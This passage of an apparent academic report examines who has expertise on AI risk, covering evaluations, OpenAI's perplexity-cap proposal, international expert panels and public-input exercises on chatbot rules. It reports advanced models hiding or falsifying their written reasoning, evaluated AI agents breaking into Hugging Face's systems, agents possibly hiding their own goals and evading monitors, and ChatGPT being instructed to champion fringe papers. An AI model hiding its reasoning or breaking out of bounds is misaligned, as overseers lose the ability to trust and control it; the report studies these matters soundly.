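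The sample is small, all the proposals came from one model, and the researchers sometimes judged work outside their own specialism. More senior people judging their colleagues' proposals might agree more. The result also concerns which research is worth doing, and is little evidence of whether the same people would agree on what an experiment had found. Still, it shows that people with contributory expertise in a young field can disagree widely about what the field needs.

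### What only the companies know

A few companies hold the most recent evidence about dangerous capabilities. Mills based her November 2026 report for the news site Axios on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. According to the sources, the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Developers had relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

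Only nine employees of frontier companies took part in the Delphi study, and all participants gave their final answers a year before this report. Most of the experts were therefore estimating the danger from systems that they had never seen and that may not have existed yet. If Mills's sources are right, a relatively junior employee could know more about the current state of control than a distinguished professor.

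Outsiders have reason to be careful with these accounts, because the sources are anonymous and nobody outside the companies can repeat the tests. The companies also have a financial interest in what people believe. Holding back a model loses a company money, so staff who call a model unsafe are speaking against the company's interest. But a warning that a model is frighteningly powerful can impress investors and customers. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

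Discrimination, or judging the speaker rather than the science, helps here, but it works best when people combine it with whatever outsiders can check. A mathematical proof is the easiest case, since a mathematician can verify it without access to the model that produced it. When a company claims to have contained a model in an internal test, outsiders have nothing comparable to examine.

Test scores are somewhere in between. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it announced a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games designed to measure general intelligence. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, ARC Prize, which made the test, ran the same model with its own software and got 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize published both figures on launch day, and OpenAI later revised five of the metrics it had published. R&D World explained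 that OpenAI's software preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

Both scores were accurate. The higher one shows what the model can do with OpenAI's help, and the lower one shows what it does under the test-maker's standard conditions. A reader who saw only the company's announcement would not have known that the difference mattered. ARC Prize could point it out because it understood the test, had access to the model and did not depend on OpenAI's software.

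SecureBio and AISI can provide the same kind of check on safety, but only for the model versions that a company gives them. Their checks would be stronger if they could choose which internal models to test and publish the results without permission. Governments could also protect employees who describe what they have seen. These employees would not have to be right about everything, because they would mainly help outsiders learn which tests to ask for.

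### Language models as possible experts

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue it plausibly, and most of the systems discussed here are built around one. These models are an awkward case for Collins, whose strong interactional hypothesis holds that people can become fluent in a field through talk alone. A program that has learned little except language might seem to be exactly what his theory allows for.

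Collins answers that people learn a specialist language by living among those who speak it, whereas models learn from written text. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue that scientists learn what to read and what to ignore through long face-to-face contact with colleagues. Weber's colleagues relied on this kind of knowledge when they ignored his 1996 paper, and their reasons do not appear in the paper itself. On this account, models usually repeat mainstream science only because it dominates the technical material on the internet. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) add that a familiar body of writing can dominate so much that a model gives the standard answer even after someone has changed the question so that this answer makes no sense.

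To test the argument, Collins and his co-authors told several models that LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked them to write this up for a physics journal. Only one or two flagged that a neutron star cannot be that heavy, and none flagged that LIGO could not have detected such a massive system.

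They also built misleading versions of ChatGPT. Two physicists chose ten papers on each of two subjects from viXra, an online archive of unorthodox science, uploaded them, and told ChatGPT to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. On the fine-structure constant, a basic number in atomic physics, the physicists scored each of the ordinary version's answers between six and ten out of ten. The altered version's answers were just as fluent but mostly scored zero. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject and required no access to the model's training.

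The demonstration shows how easily someone could deceive the public with a model that sounds like an expert. It is weaker evidence about what models understand, because the altered version was following its instructions. An actor told to defend the same ten papers would also have scored zero. The question about the neutron star is better evidence, but the researchers did not report how physicists from other specialisms would have done on it, and even astronomers had done badly in Collins's 2015 game. The altered versions also ran on GPT-5.1, which several generations of models have since replaced. *More problems of large language models* (2026) lists 13 kinds of failure with an example of each. The examples show that these failures occur, but not how common they are or whether newer models still fail in the same ways.

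The abilities of current models are hard to fit into the scheme. A model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis has added to mathematics, which in a person would count as contributory expertise. Models also contribute to safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods to reduce ten known faults in other models, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the faults and largely preserved the models' general ability. None of these systems had spent years talking to colleagues in a laboratory. Collins could say that human mathematicians and engineers chose the problems and recognised the value of the answers, but socialisation would then be necessary for directing the work, not for doing it.

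Models are less good at judging which work is worth doing. On the 92 pairs of safety proposals in TASTE, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred 60 per cent of the time, while other researchers did so 77 per cent of the time. The other models did no better than chance. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two proposals was reversed. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. The models that wrote up an impossible neutron star may have had the same fault, since they followed the request without questioning it.

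*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers similar evidence on a much larger scale. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025, and the researchers compared these with papers scientists published in 2026. The models covered many of the same topics but rarely proposed the same concrete plans. Experts who did not know which proposals came from a model rated the models' work closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in its chance of success.

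This pattern gives Collins some support, because a sense of what is promising is the kind of thing he thinks people learn from one another. Another possible explanation is that developers can train a model on mathematics by rewarding correct answers, but nobody can mark a research proposal right or wrong in the same way. If that is the cause, models may improve once developers collect enough expert judgements to train them on, without anything resembling life in a laboratory. The human standard is also uncertain, because the researchers in TASTE hardly agreed at first. An imitation game in which safety researchers questioned a current model and one of their colleagues would test Collins's claim more directly.

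Even a model that won such a game would be a doubtful adviser on its own safety. A human expert can be mistaken or have an interest in the answer, but the models that Mills's sources described sometimes produced false accounts of how they had reached their answers. The companies that sell models also shape those models' answers, and Collins and his co-authors point out that the methods used to remove harmful answers could also insert misleading ones. A model might still help a citizen understand a technical report or find a flaw in it, because the citizen can check its suggestions against the report, but its assurance that it is safe comes with nothing the citizen can check.

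## Which questions about AI risk experts can settle

When a company is deciding whether to release a model, evaluators can tell it what the model did in their tests and forecasters can estimate what might happen after release, but no specialist can discover by research how much danger other people ought to accept. Collins and Evans sorted sciences by how soon specialists are likely to agree, from normal science through Golem science to historical and reflexive historical science. AI risk includes questions of every type, so experts' claim to settle them ranges from strong to almost none.

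### Sorting the questions

Whether a model can do a given task is often close to a question of normal science. When AISI's evaluators saw two models hack a simulated company network, that settled whether the models could do it. Specialists can establish that a model has a dangerous ability more firmly than that it lacks one, because a failed test may only mean that the testers gave the model too little time or the wrong tools. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on ARC Prize's puzzles with OpenAI's software than with ARC Prize's own.

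Experts' answers also go out of date. A UN scientific panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that pace, next year's models will manage tasks three to eight times as complex as this year's, so a finding that one model can't help anyone build a weapon is weak evidence that the next one can't.

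Whether a safeguard holds is a question for Golem science, on which specialists might agree in time. One successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but somebody may still find a way in after a hundred failed attempts. Testers can report how many hours of skilled attack a filter resisted, and they may come to agree on which kinds of filter are hard to break. How well a filter works next year will depend on who attacks it and, as the farm workers' experience with weedkiller suggests, on how people use the model. A safeguard may work until a customer's staff switch it off to save time, and people who know such workplaces can judge better than the testers how often that will happen.

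The probability of a catastrophe belongs to historical science, because nobody can rerun the next few years. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1 per cent and another at 5 per cent. If no catastrophe happens, we will have little evidence about who was the better judge, because the first gave that outcome a 99 per cent chance and the second 95 per cent. Specialists can settle parts of the question, such as whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous virus, but they are unlikely to agree on the overall probability before governments have to act.

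Forecasts about jobs and power are harder still. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, pointed out that researchers struggle to separate even AI's present effects from those of other technologies. They expected that automating office work could push many people into jobs that are hard to automate because they require social skill and dexterity, but that are already badly paid. They also described how power could build up in the companies with the most data, computing power and talent, which make the best products, win more customers and so gain more of all three. Both forecasts depend on what governments do about taxes, training and monopolies, which makes them reflexive historical science.

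No type of science determines what risk is acceptable. Whittlestone and Clarke observed that nearly everyone wants AI to respect privacy, but most people would probably give up some privacy for a life-saving treatment. Researchers can find out how much personal data a medical system needs and how many lives it might save, but these findings don't settle how many people's records a saved life is worth. Collins and Evans agree with Wynne and Jasanoff that this choice is political.

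### Forecasts that change what they predict

Structural risk resembles reflexive historical science because it depends on what people expect of one another. Whittlestone and Clarke gave the example of nuclear weapons. Many countries deter attack by keeping some launch sites secure enough to survive a first strike, and AI could make those sites easier to find and destroy. An engineer can test whether a system recognises a missile launcher in a satellite image, but whether war becomes more likely depends on what governments believe the system can do and how they respond. An exaggerated claim about the system could therefore be dangerous even if it works badly.

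Forecasts can also affect competition between developers. A company that expects a rival to release a powerful model within six months has a reason to shorten its own safety tests, so a forecast of a close race can help cause the haste it predicts. A forecast of disaster may instead look mistaken because it persuaded governments to step in.

Experts can tell a government what is likely to happen if companies keep racing, if they agree to slow down, or if the law requires independent tests, but they can't give it a single forecast of such a risk. Economists and arms control specialists can help engineers with these forecasts, but someone still has to choose among the possible futures. Collins and Evans thought that scientists should remove political influence from knowledge, and that political institutions should decide how society responds when knowledge is uncertain.

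Comparing AI risk to global warming makes the study of AI seem more reliable than it is. Climate scientists can't predict how much fuel people will burn, but they know a great deal about how a given amount of carbon dioxide affects the atmosphere. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of how companies and governments behave in an AI race. Experts on structural risk therefore deserve less deference on the overall outcome than climate scientists do, but they can still settle ordinary factual questions, such as whether companies have cut the time they spend on testing.

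Collins and Evans's scheme handles most of this well, since it admits social scientists to the technical phase and gives the public a large part in the decision. It has less to offer on the word "race", where Wynne's objection is stronger. Whittlestone and Clarke noted that news reports, technology companies and American government departments all describe AI development as a race between nations. Evidence can show whether countries are racing, but not whether they should treat AI as something to win. A government that asks its experts only how to stay ahead has already decided that they should.

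### How much evidence is enough

Values also enter questions that look purely technical. In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought it right to demand much more evidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

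Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid the problem by reporting only a probability and leaving others to act on it, because they have still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. He is right in principle, but how much this matters depends on the case. If every reasonable method gives a figure between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent, the scientist's values have hardly affected it.

In *Inserting the Public into Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that such judgements occur throughout research. Scientists choose a method, decide how to record borderline results, throw out data they consider unreliable and interpret what remains. When a mistake could hurt people outside science, she thought scientists had the same duty as anyone else to consider who would suffer. She did not think values could replace evidence or excuse a scientist for ignoring an unwelcome result.

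An evaluator testing an AI model for deception has to decide whether an ambiguous answer counts as a lie. A strict evaluator will classify some harmless answers as lies, which may delay a useful product, and a lenient one will miss some real deception. Both may then report a percentage to a minister who doesn't know they used different standards.

The size of the loss from an error determines whether a disagreement between experts matters, as a simple calculation with illustrative figures shows. Suppose that releasing an AI model brings a benefit B and, with probability p, leads to a failure that causes a loss L. If the benefit arrives either way, the expected gain from release is B − pL, so release is worthwhile on average only if p is below B/L. (If a failure would also wipe out the benefit, the threshold is B/(B + L), which is almost the same when L is much larger than B.) Suppose one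 group of experts estimates p at 1 per cent and another at 5 per cent. Their disagreement affects the decision only if B/L lies between those estimates, which means that L is between 20 and 100 times B.

| Cost of failure (L) | Break-even probability | Expected gain at 1% | Expected gain at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10B | 10% | 0.9B | 0.5B |
| 50B | 2% | 0.5B | −1.5B |
| 200B | 0.5% | −B | −9B |

If the loss from a failure is 50 times the benefit, the two estimates lead to opposite decisions. At ten times the benefit, both groups should favour release, and at 200 times, both should oppose it. Their disagreement affects the decision only if L is between 20 and 100 times B. A government might spend years trying to get experts to agree on p when it could have decided without their agreement. Researchers can help estimate how many people a failure would harm, but comparing those harms with the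 benefits requires a judgement outside their expertise.

The result also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose a failure would cost society 50B, but the company that receives the whole benefit would bear only a fifth of that, or 10B. An estimated 5 per cent chance of failure would then justify release for the company but not for everyone else. They could disagree about release even if they accepted the same evidence and probability. Comparing average losses also means treating a small chance of an enormous loss the same as a certain, smaller loss with the same average. Many people would reject that if the enormous loss were permanent.

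Weinel's version of the third wave can accommodate part of this, because he wanted the political phase to choose a standard of certainty before the experts reported. A parliament could require a company to show that the probability of failure is below 2 per cent. But it couldn't list in advance every ambiguous answer that an evaluator will have to classify. Douglas described how American thinking on this point changed. In 1983 the National Research Council wanted to keep assessing risks as separate as possible from deciding how to manage them, but its 1996 report *Understanding Risk* recommended that analysis and deliberation inform each other throughout, with possible roles for citizens as well as scientists.

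Douglas concluded that scientists should disclose these judgements and that citizens should help to guide them. This conclusion supports Jasanoff's demand that experts answer for their assumptions, and it goes further than Collins and Evans's separation of the phases allows. But it gives citizens no authority over the result. They may help decide whether missing a lie is worse than raising a false alarm, but the evaluator still has to count what the model did.

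### The proposal to limit AI by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies set shared limits on how capable their systems may become, and suggested measuring progress by perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of four. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Lower is better for both.

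In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that most methods behind modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. He published his company's own scores, although they would help competitors, and wanted developers to use the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman made the political case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

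*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Under their proposal, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit on how much smarter than people its AI could be. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not propose a figure for it, or say who would check that companies complied or what would happen to a company that didn't.

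Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. But a pretraining score does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. In Kaplan's figures, as given in the Japanese news report *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

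OpenAI's data support him. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although they were almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period had come from stages of training after pretraining. GPT-4.5 scored clearly better than either, so a limit set between its score and theirs would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.2, the more capable model. Mowshowitz still thought perplexity was highly useful, since pretraining had begun to improve quickly again.

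Kaplan's other two objections, as oaoage reports them, are that companies under a limit could change their scores by adjusting the training or the format of the test, and that they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. He found that among open-weight models (those anyone can download) with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it does, especially once a limit had left companies with no way to improve their models except at the same perplexity.

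These are questions for specialists, but they differ in type. Measuring one model's loss on a fixed text is normal science. Predicting what a cap on loss would achieve is reflexive historical science, because companies would change how they train models in response. Specialists can't fully answer that question with evidence from a period without a cap, and a government should be suspicious of any confident forecast.

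Outsiders also have trouble checking the measurements. Each company tests its models on its own code, so people can compare how quickly the companies' scores are falling but not the scores themselves. Models also divide text into pieces in different ways, which changes the scores. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, suspected the shape of OpenAI's curve might come from the way the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this, but OpenAI had admitted that it used only a small amount of text for the test.

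A related case shows how much outside checks depend on the company being checked. Anthropic commissioned METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to study how fast the company's research was accelerating. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in a year as they previously would have in two. Anthropic removed the evidence METR had found most useful from the published report, saying it might help competitors. That may be a good commercial reason, but other specialists cannot check the estimate without the evidence. A shared limit would need an independent tester with a test that no company had seen.

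Even a perfect measurement would not settle where the limit should be. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Specialists therefore can't tell from a score where the danger starts. OpenAI's condition that people must be able to monitor the models sounds more technical, and researchers can measure how often a monitor catches a model misbehaving. But whether catching it 99 times in a hundred is good enough depends on how much harm the missed case might do and who would suffer it.

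People also disagree about the purpose of the limit. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's argument that humans might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Kaplan wanted above all to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. Anthropic therefore prefers to combine several measures, including how well models evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Someone who mainly feared mass unemployment or the power of a few companies would want different measures, because how well a model predicts text isn't much of a guide to who owns it.

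Collins and Evans have the stronger argument on whether loss predicts capability, a question of measurement on which a public vote would have added nothing. Pachocki and Kaplan both have contributory expertise, and they disagreed openly using data that others could examine. Ivanov had the relevant skill, so he was able to contribute without access to either company's models.

Wynne and Jasanoff are more useful on the limit to how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. The comparison with IQ makes the limit sound like a matter of intelligence alone, and it comes from people who would have to live under the limit they were designing. In 2023 OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* said that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI, but that OpenAI did not yet know how to arrange this. According to Constantin, the 2026 proposal still left society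 to set the limit. But it asked the companies to agree on the limits and gave society no procedure for deciding. Collins and Evans could accept this criticism because they would also leave the limit to politics, but their scheme has no procedure either.

### Two international expert bodies

Governments have asked two international groups of scientists to describe the risks of AI without recommending policies. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It covers general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of task, and its second edition, of February 2026, concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable systems. Governments set this subject, which leaves out most software built for one purpose, such as programs banks use to decide on loans. People refused a mortgage by such a program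 might consider it the most important AI risk they face.

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, reported that experts disagreed about loss of control over AI. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because it would be so serious. That last view combines a forecast with a judgement about how much a small chance of disaster should matter. Two experts could agree that the probability is 2 per cent and still disagree about whether to take it seriously, without disagreeing about the facts.

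The UN General Assembly established the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It has 40 members from all regions, and Bengio is one of its two chairs, so agreement between the panel and the safety report isn't entirely independent. The Assembly asked for assessments that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it. It also restricted the panel to non-military matters, so military uses that threaten nuclear deterrence fall outside its work, even if its members know a lot about them.

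Within that restriction the panel has a wide scope. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, human rights and children. The panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. This is true of some dangers, arguably including BSE. But the warning doesn't settle when a government should act on weaker evidence, because acting early also does harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary. The panel had described the problem of inductive risk, and governments still had to decide whether they would rather risk acting too late or acting needlessly.

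In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argued that the report's definition of AI is political. He compared official definitions since 2019 and argued that they had gradually stopped mentioning the people who design and train the systems. He thought the panel had adopted its wording to appear neutral, and that governments using it would overlook human responsibility. But the report also blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment, as Salvaggio acknowledged, so its readers need not overlook that responsibility. His criticism still shows that agreement among 40 experts does not make a definition neutral. Jasanoff would expect this, because a definition helps to determine whom a law can hold responsible.

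The panel's next publication tested whether experts can avoid giving policy advice. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the incident. The panel separated what had happened from what might happen with more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that people would stay in control. This is a careful way to report on a past event, and ministers could not fairly cite it as proof of safety or disaster.

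The panel gave two explanations, which point to different policies. The default explanation was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping up with what AI could do. The second, which the panel considered more serious, was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing. A government that accepted only the first explanation might demand better security, while one that accepted the second might restrict how companies train models. The panel also suggested that AI safety might now be a matter of countries' shared security as well as how companies run themselves, and one member called for new safeguards. The panel's views don't prescribe a law, but they make some laws seem more sensible than others.

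Avoiding policy advice therefore only partly separates the two phases. It stops scientists from presenting a particular law as the result of their research, and it lets governments with very different politics use the same evidence. But scientists still have to choose which risks to study, how to define AI and which explanation of an incident to emphasise. Pamuk's double bind applies here too, because a panel that avoided every such choice would have little to tell a government.

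Collins and Evans would have good reason to support both bodies, which do some of what they wanted the Owls to do. They would probably ask for more detail on how strongly the experts agree, since a text that 40 people can sign may hide disagreement by a large minority. Wynne and Jasanoff would want people outside the panels to be able to challenge the scope and the definitions. These demands are compatible. The UN panel could publish a vote on each major finding, explain which conclusions depend on how much weight a reader gives a rare disaster, and let the public propose subjects for its next brief. Only the General Assembly can lift the ban on military subjects.

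## What members of the public have contributed to decisions about AI

Companies and governments have asked members of the public what they want from AI, mostly how it should behave or how governments should regulate it. These questions are largely about values, so even Collins and Evans would let anyone answer them. Participants have had much less chance to choose the questions, and sponsors have rarely promised to act on the answers.

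### Public rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public participation in technology, asked about a thousand Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Anthropic already trained its models with Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and train the model to prefer answers that follow them. The exercise tested whether the public could supply those principles.

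For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants voted on short statements on Polis, an online platform, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates and anything offensive, irrelevant or unintelligible, which left 275.

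The researchers selected statements by their support across two groups of participants, not by their overall popularity. Software sorted participants into the groups according to how they voted, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. If 99 per cent of the larger group (708 members) but only 60 per cent of the smaller group (386 members) supported a statement, it would score 0.59 and fail, even though about 85 per cent of all participants supported it. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supported would score 0.74 and pass.

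*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough subjects for the software to identify them as a group. Disabled people might be split between the two groups, with too few in either to lower its score. The participants approved a principle about adapting to people with disabilities, but only because most of the other participants agreed with it.

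Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's constitution emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. The public's model also explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model refused to answer.

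Public input therefore did not make the model less capable, which had been a reasonable concern. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which is often the hardest part of a moral decision.

The exercise asked participants for values and left the technical judgements to the moderators. The moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model being trained could not report anything. But an AI agent that can send email could report a crime, and the public could reasonably have views on whether it should. Participants could add rules but could not decide whether Anthropic should release a chatbot at all.

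The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights that came from this research. Nolan (2026) reported in January that Anthropic was moving from simple lists of principles to teaching its models the reasons for acting in certain ways. A thousand people can write a list of short rules by voting, but would find it much harder to write a long explanation that way. Anthropic has also begun consulting philosophers, clergy, lawyers and others, and hopes the conversations "might inform" the constitution. These people may be good at moral argument, but nobody elected them or drew them by lot to represent the public.

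### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a comparable exercise on the Model Spec, the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts selected by OpenAI, rather than the Spec itself. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt, explained their ranking and could write their own criteria for a good answer.

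An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it may seem, because OpenAI had trained the model on human preference data and its rankings may sometimes have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI also acknowledged that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback.

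Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, either on principle or because they were not feasible. OpenAI warned that it was less likely to change its highest-ranking rules. The participants influenced a decision, but they had no say in the review, and OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

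The reviewers had some good reasons for not simply following the rankings. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they might approve a permissive answer without considering that the same rule could help someone manipulate people on a huge scale. OpenAI noted that participants had judged erotica without having to weigh children's safety against it. But OpenAI, a company with a product to sell, made the political choice of how often a model may mistake a child for an adult.

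An earlier experiment gave participants more control over the result. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used a language model to turn points of agreement into a draft policy, which experts and the public revised before a final vote. A vote on the finished text lets people reject a clause that misrepresents them, although a company can still ignore the result.

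### Deliberative polls

Many people answer surveys about AI without having thought much about it. In a deliberative poll, organisers give balanced information to a representative sample of people, let them question experts and discuss the issues in small groups, and then ask them what they think.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on a deliberative poll about AI agents, held in November 2025 with 503 people from the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the project, and academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks, but were more open to this if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask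 users about their cultural norms instead of guessing.

These are mostly judgements about acceptable risk, but the preference for approval also depends on a factual assumption. Asking for approval protects people only if they read the request, and many may click "yes" without looking. Researchers could measure how often that happens, and participants might want a different safeguard if they saw the results.

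Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists two guiding questions: how people should use AI agents, and where users see the most value in them. Both assume that people will use agents. Participants could attach conditions, but neither question asked whether companies should wait before releasing agents. Meta said the forum would help companies understand what people expect, but did not name any product it had changed as a result. The Stanford lab has announced a 2026 forum with more companies.

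A poll in October 2025 came closer to a government decision. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law, which regulates algorithms that make decisions about people. They discussed topics including work, healthcare, housing and the legal duties of companies that develop or use such algorithms. Participants could judge real provisions, but the law defined their subject, which did not include generative AI.

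The organisers also surveyed 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado as control groups. If opinion changes among people who deliberate but not among similar people who don't, the deliberation is a more likely cause than something in the news. The Colorado groups were small, so only a large difference between them would be convincing.

### Citizens' panels in Belgium and Switzerland

Citizens' panels usually meet for longer and write their own recommendations. The Belgian government held one in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. According to the presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), 60 Belgians chosen by lot met over three weekends, heard speakers from universities and business, and agreed on nine messages to policymakers.

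In their message on work, they distinguished quite well between what experts could tell them and what they wanted. They repeated an estimate, which they credited to the International Monetary Fund, that AI would change about 60 per cent of workers' jobs and eliminate 7 per cent of jobs, and noted that specialists had no accurate forecast. They then said that AI should help people without replacing them, and that employers should use the time it saves to improve work instead of just cutting costs. They suggested that a tax on robots might pay for retraining. Economists would have to estimate how much the tax would raise.

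The panel also widened the question. The government had asked what direction the European Union should take on AI. The citizens asked how countries would pay for social security if people did less of the work, and whether a few companies, most of them outside Europe, should have so much power over the technology. Neither subject would have come up in a safety assessment of a particular model.

The citizens on the panel had less influence over what happened next. Belgium had recently concluded negotiations on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, so the panel's report came too late to shape it. The citizens wrote that they had done their part and expected decision-makers to follow up. According to the Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, the prime minister said the results "can feed into" European policies, and a vice-president of the European Commission said they could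 inspire all levels of government. In these replies, neither official named a proposal that a government would adopt or explained why it would reject one.

A newer example comes from Switzerland, though a university ran it. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on four days of meetings in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. They received 734 replies to a survey, found 177 people willing to attend all four days, and chose 40 of them by a weighted lottery. People on the political right made up 11.2 per cent of those who answered the survey but only 6.8 per cent of the volunteers. The lottery partly corrected this by raising their share to 8.1 per cent.

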